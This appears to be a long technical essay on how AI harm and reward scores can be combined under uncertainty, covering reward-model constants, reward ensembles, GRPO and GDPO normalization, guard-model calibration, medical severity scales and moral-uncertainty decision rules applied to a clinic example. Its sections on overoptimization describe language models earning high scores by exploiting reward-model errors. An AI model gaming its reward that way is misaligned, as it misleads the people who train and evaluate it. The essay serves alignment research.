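In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the minimum and median of several models' scores "meaningless" if the models have learned different constants. They add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two responses' scores, which pushes the scores for each prompt to centre on zero. They note that models trained on labels for single texts, such as toxicity ratings, need no adjustment because they have no free constant.

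Centring is a reasonable fix when the models are all estimating the same thing, but it suits harm less well because zero marks a typical answer to the prompt rather than a harmless one. If both answers to a prompt are dangerous, their scores still add up to about zero, and the less dangerous one gets a positive score.

The zero can also be the score of a particular answer. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the score of a reference answer, then replaces the result with the log of the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference. Improving an answer that is already good therefore adds less and less to its score. Suppose one answer scores 3 points above the reference on helpfulness but 2 below it on harmlessness, while another scores 0.5 and 0.3 above it. The first answer has the higher total if the differences are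 added directly (1 versus 0.8), but the second does if the logs are added (−1.03 versus −2.18).

The drawback is that the result of adding up the scores now depends on where the zero is set. If the reference answer were 6 points better on both measures, the log totals would be −11.05 and −11.21, and the first answer would again rank higher.

### Reference points in inverse reward design

Robotics researchers had already encountered arbitrary zeros. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so the function gives lava an arbitrary value. The paper's method treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. Since the places where she tested the robot contained no lava, a function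 that penalizes lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot samples many reward functions that fit the evidence, scores each route by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and takes the route with the highest score. Some of the sampled functions penalize lava, so the robot goes around it.

In this method each reward is a weighted sum of a route's features, such as how much grass it crosses. Shifting the zero of a feature therefore moves the sampled rewards by different amounts. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show what can follow when the robot has two actions. Shift the features so that those of the second action are all zero. That action now scores 0 under every sampled function, while the first scores below 0 under any function that ranks it lower. The robot picks the second action unless every sampled function prefers the first. Had the designer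 zeroed the first action's features, the robot would have favoured the first in the same way. "Rewards need a reference point", they write, and they try three:

| What the robot subtracts from each reward | What it does when rewards are very uncertain |
|---|---|
| The reward of its starting state | Tries to stay where it is |
| The average reward of its behaviour in training | Tries to behave as it did in training |
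| The log of the sum of e^reward over all possible routes | Picks a route that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every function |

The first two resemble baselines for harm. Staying put is like a default action of doing nothing, and training behaviour is like customary practice. The third is close to minimax regret, because the log of a sum of exponentials is roughly the largest reward when one route's reward is much larger than the others. Like minimax regret, it also depends on which options are available.

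The average from training worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. As with reward models, the unit comes from an assumption about noisy choice, namely that a route is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be taken as one with a reward 1 point lower.

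In the main experiments, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward function literally. The cautious robot would also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later paper, keeps the reference point by listing comparison with a set of baseline features as one way to plan cautiously.

### The worst of five reward models

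Language-model researchers started using worst-case scores to deal with *overoptimization*. This happens when a model trained hard to get high scores from one reward model ends up producing answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training comparisons and to grade the results. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

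In one test, Coste and colleagues had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest combined score. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization when they added a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

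The paper describes no step that centres or rescales the five models' scores, though two of its rules, the lowest score (as shown above) and the variance, depend on the constants. In the example with answers A and B, adding 3 to Model 2's scores also switches the choice from B to A under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, a value Coste and colleagues used. Their method probably worked because five models with the same data, settings and pretrained base ended up with similar constants.

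Such an ensemble addresses a narrower uncertainty than how to define harm. Its five models all estimate the same quantity from the same choices, so they share a unit by design. A model trained on wellbeing and another trained on deception would not share a unit by design.

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested ensembles with anchored constants. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Taking the lowest score worked less well overall than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, so anchoring makes the minimum meaningful but doesn't make it the best rule. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind corrected mistakes that all members shared. Models trained for factual accuracy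 wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Similarly, if every group of raters overlooks some kind of harm, taking the worst of their scores will not account for it.

Ensembles also take a lot of compute, and follow-up work looked for versions that need less. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) replaces the ensemble with an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one network several scoring layers and recommends using the lowest score rather than the mean, so researchers still disagreed about whether to use the minimum.

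### Normalizing each reward before adding

Current training methods often set the scale of rewards from the answers a model happens to produce. GRPO normalizes the sum of the rewards within a group of answers, while GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them up.

Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer gets 1 point for passing an honesty test and 1 point for passing a harmlessness test. If the first answer fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts their mean (0.5) and divides by their standard deviation (0.71, computed with *n* − 1), which gives −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. GRPO again gives −0.71 and 0.71, so the second answer gets no more credit for passing both tests than for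 passing one.

GDPO normalizes the two tests separately. A test that both answers fail contributes zero, and a test that only the second answer passes contributes −0.71 for the first answer and 0.71 for the second. If the second answer passes one test, the totals are still −0.71 and 0.71, but if it passes both, they are −1.41 and 1.41. A final step normalizes these sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards, and training sometimes failed without this step.

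Liu and colleagues compared the methods on using software tools correctly and on solving mathematics problems within a length limit.

| Model and task | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool use | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
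| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the other gains were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few benchmarks. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO made tool use much worse, and the smaller model never produced the correct format. In that experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could change the total far more than format could. This difference in range can't fully explain the failure, because ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards and got the format right 76% of the time.

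Changing the weights on rewards has little effect when one reward is much easier to earn. With the 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and the share rose clearly only at 0.25. Granting the length reward only to correct answers had a much larger effect under GDPO, raising accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

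Developers have since used GDPO to train models that design molecules (*C-MORAL* (2026)), improve prompts for image generators (*APE* (2026)) and turn sheet music into programs (*Decomposer* (2026)). Giving each score equal influence is a sensible starting point in these uses. But with harm scores, GDPO, like other narrow normalization, discards how much more harmful one answer is than another. If one of two answers is 100 units less harmful on W and 1 unit more harmful on D, it gets 0.71 for W and −0.71 for D. These cancel, so the model learns nothing from the pair, and normalizing across the batch afterwards cannot recover the net difference of 99 units.

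### A probability of harm is not an amount of harm

Many AI products use a *guard model*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt or answer is harmful. This probability doesn't measure how large the harm would be. For example, a classifier might give an insult a 99% probability of being harmful, and give only 30% to a chemistry answer that may help someone make a poison. If the insult would do 1 unit of harm and the poison 100, the expected harms are 0.99 and 30. Choosing the text with the lower probability would mean choosing the chemistry answer, which has the larger expected harm.

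Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether moderation scores track severity. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from a passing mention to an attempt. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. This is only slightly better than the 0.79 it would have scored by putting every post in the higher group, which held 65% of the posts. On all four levels its average F1 was only 0.40, and it assigned too many posts to the most severe level. A language model that had clinical definitions of each level in its prompt reached 0.56 on the four-way task. The same psychiatrist wrote those definitions and labelled the posts, which may have raised the model's score.

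Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, used classifier outputs directly as moral scores. They trained one model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined the models' scores by expected choiceworthiness, giving each theory equal credence. The utilitarian model gives a number for wellbeing. The deontological score is the probability that an action is permissible, and the virtue score is the emotional tone of the character trait that best fits the action. Takeshita and colleagues note that a probability is not itself a degree of choiceworthiness, but still use it as one. They then apply narrow variance normalization.

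The combination matched common moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the best single model. This is some evidence that the three models make different mistakes. It does not validate the scale, because the test only measured whether actions were classified correctly as wrong, not how wrong they were. If a classifier assigns both murder and a broken promise a probability near 1 of being impermissible, their scores will be nearly the same, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore the difference in severity.

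### Taking the highest category score

Some systems score several categories of harm and act on the highest. Even if the categories were equally severe, this would require the probabilities to be equally reliable. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 really are harmful. The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, which sorts predictions into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

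ECE = Σ (share of predictions in band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for nine guard models. Every model's average error was above 10%. Errors varied widely between datasets, with Llama-Guard's ranging from 9% on one set of prompts to 68% on another. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. A model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to evade safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. They left out commercial moderation services because those services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

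Newer guard models can do better, but not all do. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a guard model that gives only a label, which a simple correction cut to 1.5%. A guard model that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. A system that took the higher of these two guards' scores would use the reasoning guard's score almost every time that guard flagged anything, however mild the harm. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores can also shift when a text is paraphrased without a change of meaning.

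A calibrated probability also depends on how common harm is. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares how probable a text is among unsafe texts with how probable it is among safe ones. It turns the ratio into a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. A score of 0.9 then means that the text is 9 times as probable among unsafe texts. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the odds that this one is unsafe are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%. Correcting for the base rate multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it adds a constant to their log. Two categories with different base rates therefore have different zeros on the log scale, much like two reward models with different constants, and a category may score highest only because the developers overestimated its base rate.

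### Severity scales with written levels

Medical evaluators can make levels comparable more directly, by describing them. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates answers from 0 to 5 in each of several categories, with written examples for levels 1, 3 and 5. Among treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" is a 5 and suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. The overall risk is the highest rating in any category. The framework does not add the ratings because it treats them as giving only an order. Taking the highest rating suits such a scale, provided that a 5 in one category is as bad as a 5 in another. The descriptions draw on established categories of medication error, so evaluators can check this against something other than the scores.

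*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has several judges score an answer on seven dimensions and takes the median score for each. It flags an answer as critical if any dimension reaches 0.4, and separately reports a weighted average. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.4 on one dimension and zero on the rest is critical with an average of about 0.06, while an answer that scores 0.39 on all seven is not critical, although its average is 0.39.

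Other scales contain an exchange rate that is easy to miss. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts rate medical actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 is a severe harm of commission, and failing to recommend one rated 9 is a severe harm of omission. Both are in the same severity tier, so the scale gives doing harm no more weight than allowing it. Someone who accepts Kamm's view of the trolley case would want a different exchange rate.

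*SciHazard* (2026) writes its rate down. For answers to dangerous scientific questions, the harm score is

*S* = *H* × *R* × (*E* + *N*) / 8

where *H* is the severity of the hazard from 1 to 5, *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise, *E* is how usable the answer is, and *N* is how much risk it adds to what was already available, both from 1 to 4. Fully usable instructions for a hazard of severity 5 that add almost nothing new score 5 × 5/8, or 3.1. Fully usable and entirely new instructions for a hazard of severity 3 score 3. Some people would rank these the other way round, and the formula lets them see exactly what they disagree with. It also treats ratings as amounts: a hazard of severity 4 counts as exactly twice one of severity 2, which the order of the levels alone cannot justify.

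### Guidance without an exchange rate

*Claude's Constitution* lists severity, the probability of harm and the number of people affected, alongside counterfactual impact and proximate cause. It says that harms to a whole society are generally worse than local ones, but not how much weight each factor should get relative to the others. It therefore does not settle how much more severe a harm must be to outweigh the fact that the information is freely available. Anthropic left this open deliberately because it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself.

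There is a fair case for relying on Claude's judgement, because a formula like *SciHazard*'s applies the same rate to cases its designers never imagined, and judgement can take account of details that no rating captures. But the weights Claude applies must then come from training, including any scores its developers used there, and outsiders can only infer them from its choices, much as Ross proposed inferring *w* from judgements about cases. If two of Claude's choices implied ranges for *w* that do not overlap, its judgement might be inconsistent, or it might have noticed something about one of the cases that W and D leave out.

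## Rules that need less than a common scale

Some decision rules are meant to work without the exchange rate *w* between lost wellbeing (W) and deception (D). The table shows the results of applying six of them to the clinic's three actions when W and D each have a credence of 0.5, and what each rule relies on instead of *w*.

| Rule | Actions it leaves open | What it relies on instead of *w* |
|---|---|---|
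| Reject only dominated actions | All three | Nothing |
| Follow the most credible concept | Withhold or tell at once (a tie) | Which concept has more credence |
| Add up each action's ranks | All three (a tie) | Which other actions are on the list |
| Let the concepts bargain, with a lottery if they fail to agree | Tell in stages | What happens if they fail to agree |
| Give one concept absolute priority | Withhold if W comes first, tell at once if D does | The order of priority |
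| Limit the probability of harm | Tell in stages, if a score of 4 or more on either measure counts as harm | Which scores count as harm |

These rules matter most when *w* does not exist, which can happen because a harm concept has no magnitudes to convert.

### Concepts that only rank or forbid

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, calls this the problem of *structural diversity*. Some moral theories assign each option a number, while others only rank the options. An extreme libertarian theory might only sort options into permissible and impermissible. Other theories have several dimensions of value, or infinite values. Tarsney suggests that this two-way sorting may be all that these theories have in common, since a moral theory's essential job is to guide action.

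Suppose the clinic's designers add a concept of this kind, R, on which withholding a result harms the patient and the other two actions do not. R has no degrees. The credences are now 0.4 in W, 0.3 in D and 0.3 in R. Tarsney describes three ways to combine such concepts, and each leads to a different action here.

*Structural enrichment* gives R the numbers it lacks. If the designers score withholding 1 on R and the other actions 0, then normalize all three measures by variance, the assistant tells the patient in stages. Tarsney objects that this amounts to "making things up", because nothing in R supports those numbers.

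*Structural depletion* instead discards the numbers in W and D and keeps only the action that is best under each concept. Telling at once is best under D and permissible under R, so the concepts that support it have a total credence of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for withholding and 0.3 for telling in stages. The assistant therefore tells her at once.

*Multi-stage aggregation* first averages across the concepts that have comparable numbers. If *w* is 1, W and D together favour withholding. The second stage treats them as a single block with a credence of 0.7, which outweighs the 0.3 in R, so the assistant withholds the result.

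Tarsney tentatively defends the third approach as the least bad, since it neither invents information nor discards it at the first stage. It still needs *w*, though only for concepts that have magnitudes. The second stage can also give a tiny difference too much weight. At *w* = 1.99, withholding and telling in stages have almost the same expected harm under W and D, 2.985 and 2.991. R forbids withholding and allows telling in stages, yet the whole 0.7 still counts for withholding.

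### Rejecting only dominated actions

An action is dominated if some alternative beats it on at least one concept and matches or beats it on all the others. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto. She would enjoy them equally and mostly believes that animal welfare has no moral value, but she has some credence in the view that it does. No theory she takes seriously favours the foie gras, so she should order the risotto.

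This rule uses only each concept's ranking and makes no comparison between concepts. In the clinic it rejects the false alarm and the false all-clear. It cannot choose among the three remaining actions, because W and D rank them in opposite orders. It also cannot settle whether a doctor should give Treatment 2 or nothing, because the two medical measures rank these options differently. Adding concepts to the list usually leaves more choices unsettled, because an action escapes rejection as soon as one concept ranks it above each alternative.

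The rule can also demand a lot when most concepts rank the options equally. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine George, who could spend his savings on his dream car or on saving a child's life. He is confident that morality permits either, but has a little credence in a theory on which buying the car is gravely wrong. Saving the child is then the only undominated choice, however small that credence is.

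### Following the favourite

The simplest rule that gives an answer in every case is to act on the most credible concept and ignore the rest. With a credence of 0.51 in W, the assistant withholds the result, and with 0.51 in D, it tells her at once. It never tells her in stages, because that option doesn't rank first under either concept.

The result depends on how finely one divides the concepts. In a 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, Harry Lloyd describes a person with 1% credence in each of 98 theories that rank action A best and B worst. The person has the remaining 2% in a theory with the opposite ranking, and has to do B because that is the largest single share. The clinic could easily face the same problem. If W has a credence of 0.4 and three versions of D have 0.2 each, the clinic has to follow W, although the designers think some version of D is more likely to be right.

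One can avoid this by picking the *favourite option*, the action most likely to be the best. In the example, that is telling her at once, which has a 0.6 probability of being best. But this rule still ignores how much is at stake. In a case from MacAskill, a doctor named Susan has enough of a drug to cure either one human patient or two chimpanzees. Splitting it would restore the human to 99% health and each chimpanzee to 50%. Susan is unsure whether chimpanzees' welfare matters as much as ours or not at all. Splitting the drug is nearly best on both views but best on neither, so the rule never selects it. Even if her credence that chimpanzees don't matter is only 51%, the rule has her give the human all of it, for one extra percentage point of health. Nobody treats factual uncertainty like this. As Tarsney points out, someone who did would drink coffee that had a 49% chance of containing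 a deadly poison.

Ignoring stakes can lead to more harm on every concept, whatever units are used. In a case adapted from Tarsney, with values turned into harms, an assistant has equal credence in three concepts and makes three choices in a row. In each choice, the first option does 10 units of harm on one concept and none on the other two. The second option does 1 unit on each of those two and none on the first. The first option does less harm on two of the three concepts, so the assistant picks it every time. If the first option is worse on a different concept each time, the total is 10 units of harm on every concept. Always picking the second option would have done 2 units on each.

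### Adding up ranks

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill recommends the Borda rule, a voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. One then averages the scores across theories, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. *Moral Uncertainty* extends this approach to cases where some theories assign numbers to options and others only rank them. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* considers Borda voting for AI systems in societies whose members hold different values.

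In the clinic, withholding scores 2 on W and −2 on D, telling at once scores −2 on W and 2 on D, and telling in stages scores 0 on both. With equal credence in W and D, all three options tie. If the credence in D rises to 0.51, telling at once wins, and it would still win even if it did 10,000 units of harm on W instead of 10.

Adding one inferior option can also break the tie in any direction. If the new option is a clumsier way of telling her in stages, which scores 4 on both measures instead of 3, nobody would choose it. But the original version now beats one more option on each concept, so telling in stages wins with an average of 1. Adding a clumsier way of withholding (1 on W and 6 on D) makes withholding win instead, and adding a clumsier way of telling her at once (11 on W and 1 on D) makes telling at once win.

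Tarsney thinks this sensitivity to the list of options makes sense only if ranks are a proxy for hidden magnitudes. If six options fall between two actions in a ranking, the actions probably differ by more than if none do. But if a concept has no magnitudes, ranks can't be a proxy for them. The rule does contain an exchange rate, since it treats a step in one ranking as equal to a step in any other, and the list of options determines how many steps there are.

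Combining Borda scores with variance normalization, as MacAskill does when some theories have numbers and others don't, can also give too much weight to a theory that treats most options as equally bad. Tarsney imagines ten theories that rank a million options and agree that only the same hundred are good. Nine of the theories also rank the bad options in detail, while the tenth treats them as equally bad. This shrinks the tenth theory's variance so much that each step in its ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a step in one of the others. With a credence of 2%, it has more weight among the good options than the other nine together. (Tarsney says 1%, which is slightly too low.) A concept of harm that forbids most things would have the same advantage over one that distinguishes degrees of harm.

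### Bargaining between concepts

Two people can agree on a price without comparing how happy the deal makes them. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have explored whether moral theories could settle their differences in the same way, using a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each theory gets an imaginary representative. The representatives start from a *disagreement point*, which is what happens if they make no deal, and they settle on the option with the largest product of gains over that point. For W and D this means maximizing

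[*d*_W − *H*_W(*a*)] × [*d*_D − *H*_D(*a*)]

where *d*_W and *d*_D are the harms at the disagreement point, and neither factor may be negative. Doubling every D score doubles the product for every option, so the choice stays the same. For the same reason, a concept cannot win by declaring enormous stakes.

Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into the *Moral Marketplace Theory*, which builds on Lloyd's earlier *property rights theory*. Lloyd's theory divides an agent's resources between moral theories in proportion to her credence in each, and each share is spent as that theory recommends. If Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens, she splits her donations 60 to 40. The theories' representatives depart from this split only if a contract would make both better off. For example, if two representatives have equal shares, and one would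 spend its share on raising the birth rate and the other on lowering it, they do better to buy malaria nets together.

When the options can't be divided, each representative instead gets a lottery ticket, and its chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flooded mine in which 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in separate shafts. Someone has equal credence in a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

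| Option | Animals count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, saving 6 giraffes and 12 canaries | 18 | 9 |
| Coin toss between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

The coin toss is what happens without a deal. Both representatives prefer to leave the shafts alone, so they agree on that. (Kaczmarek and colleagues score this option 16 and 8, which does not fit the number of animals it saves, but the result is the same.)

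In the clinic, a coin toss between withholding the news and telling her at once gives expected harms of 5 on W and 2.5 on D. Telling her in stages gives 3 on each, and D's representative refuses this because 3 is more than the 2.5 expected from the coin toss. The best deal is to tell her in stages with a probability of 77% and at once with a probability of 23%, which lowers the expected harms to about 4.6 on W and 2.3 on D. Kaczmarek and colleagues also offer a version of their theory without lotteries. It picks the most probable action in the deal, which here is telling her in stages.

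This deal implies an exchange rate. Near the deal, maximizing the product of the gains is the same as minimizing W + *w*D, where *w* is W's gain divided by D's. The gains are 0.417 and 0.179, so *w* is 2.33. With bargaining, the designers don't choose *w* directly, but it depends partly on the disagreement point, for which there are several candidates. Lloyd lists two others that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention: doing nothing, and an imaginary outcome that is as bad under each theory as the worst option under that theory. The table shows how the clinic's result varies with the disagreement point.

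| Disagreement point | The three actions | With the false alarm | With the false all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the concepts' favourites | Mostly tell in stages | Mostly tell in stages | Mostly tell in stages |
| Worst score on each concept | Mostly tell in stages | Tell at once | Withhold |
| Doing nothing | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

If the disagreement point is the worst score on each concept, the outcome depends on useless options, as it did when the designers equalized ranges. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the assistant withholds the result, because doing nothing is already ideal for W and its representative has nothing to gain from a deal. Using the lottery as the disagreement point avoids both problems, but Lloyd objects that it disadvantages risk-averse theories. In one of his cases, a donor has 60% credence in a risk-averse theory that favours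 global health, and the theory's representative accepts half of her money rather than risk getting none. Dividing the money itself removes this disadvantage, but the disadvantage seems to return when the options are indivisible, because the Moral Marketplace Theory then uses a lottery too.

Bargaining works poorly when there are only two options, because there is usually no compromise available. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a person with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. The lottery version gives them a 10% chance of pushing him, which one of the three authors finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive". The version without lotteries follows the more credible theory. This works well for the lie that saves eight billion people, because a ban on lying with a credence of one in a million is overruled. But a doctor with 0.6 credence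 in harm measured against no treatment would withhold Treatment 2, losing 30 lives per 100 patients, because bargaining ignores the unit that the two medical measures share.

The outcome of the bargain also depends on how many decisions one bundles together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian theory, on which the money matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters most. If she treats this as one decision, the bargain follows each theory on the choice that matters most to it: she lets the two die and gives the money to preventing extinction. If she treats it as two, each is a coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that her options are whatever plans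 she is able to decide on now, which include all four combinations but not a plan for the rest of her life. This works well for people, but software can settle on a policy for every future patient at once, so the bargain would cover far more decisions for the clinic's assistant than for a doctor.

Bargaining also requires every concept to have an interval scale. W and D have one, but R yields only a yes or a no. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) models compromise differently, as a parliament with delegates in proportion to credence, where an option's chance of winning is its share of the votes.

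### Absolute priority

A *lexical* rule ranks the concepts. The assistant minimizes harm under the first concept and consults the second only to break ties, so no harm under the second, however large, can outweigh the smallest harm under the first. This amounts to setting *w* at nearly zero or at infinity, which is the most extreme comparison available.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) allows ties in the ranking and settles them with a second method. Its test case is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, Hal can steal now or wait two hours for a delivery, with a 60% chance of dying in each hour. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die.

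The second method is *hypothetical retrospection*, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed. One imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against a policy if another policy could have led to a better outcome *and* had better prospects when the choice was made. A policy's *non-acceptability* is

*N* = Σ (probability of outcome) × (number of objections to it)

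and the planner picks the policy with the lowest *N*. If each death scores −10, the expected score is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. Hal dies in 84% of cases if he waits, and each time he can reproach himself for not stealing, so *N* is 0.84. Stealing kills somebody 40% of the time, but its *N* is 0 because the alternative had worse prospects.

Kolker and colleagues ran a longer version with a delivery due in 200 minutes, separate theories for Hal's and Carla's interests, and sometimes a ban on stealing.

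| Priorities | What Hal does | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Steals | 0 |
| Carla first | Waits | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban on stealing all equal | Steals | 0.237 |

Someone may still have grounds for complaint despite the zeros. When Carla is ranked first, her theory blocks every objection made on Hal's behalf. Compared with waiting, stealing improves Hal's expected score by 1.28 and worsens Carla's by 1.10. Averaging would therefore switch from stealing to waiting if Carla's life counted for about 16% more than Hal's. A lexical ranking cannot express a 16% difference because it can only treat the two lives as equal or give one absolute priority.

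When the concepts have equal rank, counting objections replaces the exchange rate. In the clinic, where the outcomes are certain, an action gets one objection each time a concept ranks an alternative above it. Each of the three actions gets two objections, so they tie, as they do under the Borda rule. But Kolker and colleagues delete dominated policies before counting, so adding a clumsy version of one action would not break the tie.

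Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, assess a similar design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in which an agent learns to maximize values one at a time, in a fixed order. They think it improves on designs with a single reward function, because several functions can represent different moral reasons. They mainly object that a fixed order makes one reason outrank another in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. With D ranked first, the clinic's assistant would have to cause any amount of distress to avoid a trivial omission.

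### Limits on the probability of harm

A system could estimate how likely an action is to cause any harm, rather than how much, and reject the action if the probability is too high. Probabilities all run from 0 to 1, so estimates from rival theories are comparable without normalization.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how to do this when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Harm is an event *H* that either happens or does not, and each theory τ gives it a probability in a context *x*, which includes the proposed action. The system updates its credence in each theory as data come in. It then takes the worst case over the plausible theories:

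P(*H* | *x*, true theory) ≤ max P(*H* | *x*, τ), over all plausible τ

A theory is plausible if its credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and every more credible theory. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of harm is 2%, 5% and 40% under them, respectively. The third theory's fraction is 0.1. If α is 0.2, the third theory is not plausible and the worst case is 5%. If α is 0.05, it is plausible and the worst case is 40%. The credence-weighted average is 6.7%. A system with a 10% limit would therefore allow the action if it used the average or the worst case with α at 0.2, but reject it if it used the worst case with α at 0.05.

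The inequality holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial credence. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions and "exploded" if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005. With a very low α, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α near 1, the system rejected few actions and the agent often exploded. With α in between, the method did about as well as a limit on the average probability. The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates. If every action carried a 10% risk, an agent taking 25 of them would explode 93% of the time.

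The method works with any definition of harm that yields a yes or no, and Bengio and colleagues do not choose between the measures of Richens and colleagues and those of Beckers and colleagues. Someone therefore has to decide which events count as harm, and has to compare magnitudes to do so. Suppose that in the clinic a score of 4 or more on either measure counts as harm. Withholding is then harmful on D and telling at once is harmful on W, each with a credence of 0.5, and telling in stages is harmless on both. Any limit below 50% leaves only telling in stages. If the cut-off for D is 6 instead, withholding passes too. If it is 3, the system rejects all three actions, but an assistant that sends nothing has in effect withheld the result. Choosing the cut-offs means deciding how much deception is as serious as 4 units of lost wellbeing, which *w* was supposed to specify.

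A yes-or-no event treats a rash and a death alike, so designers could set separate limits, such as 10% for a rash and 0.001% for a death. These limits again imply a comparison between the two harms, since the limit for a death is 10,000 times as strict.

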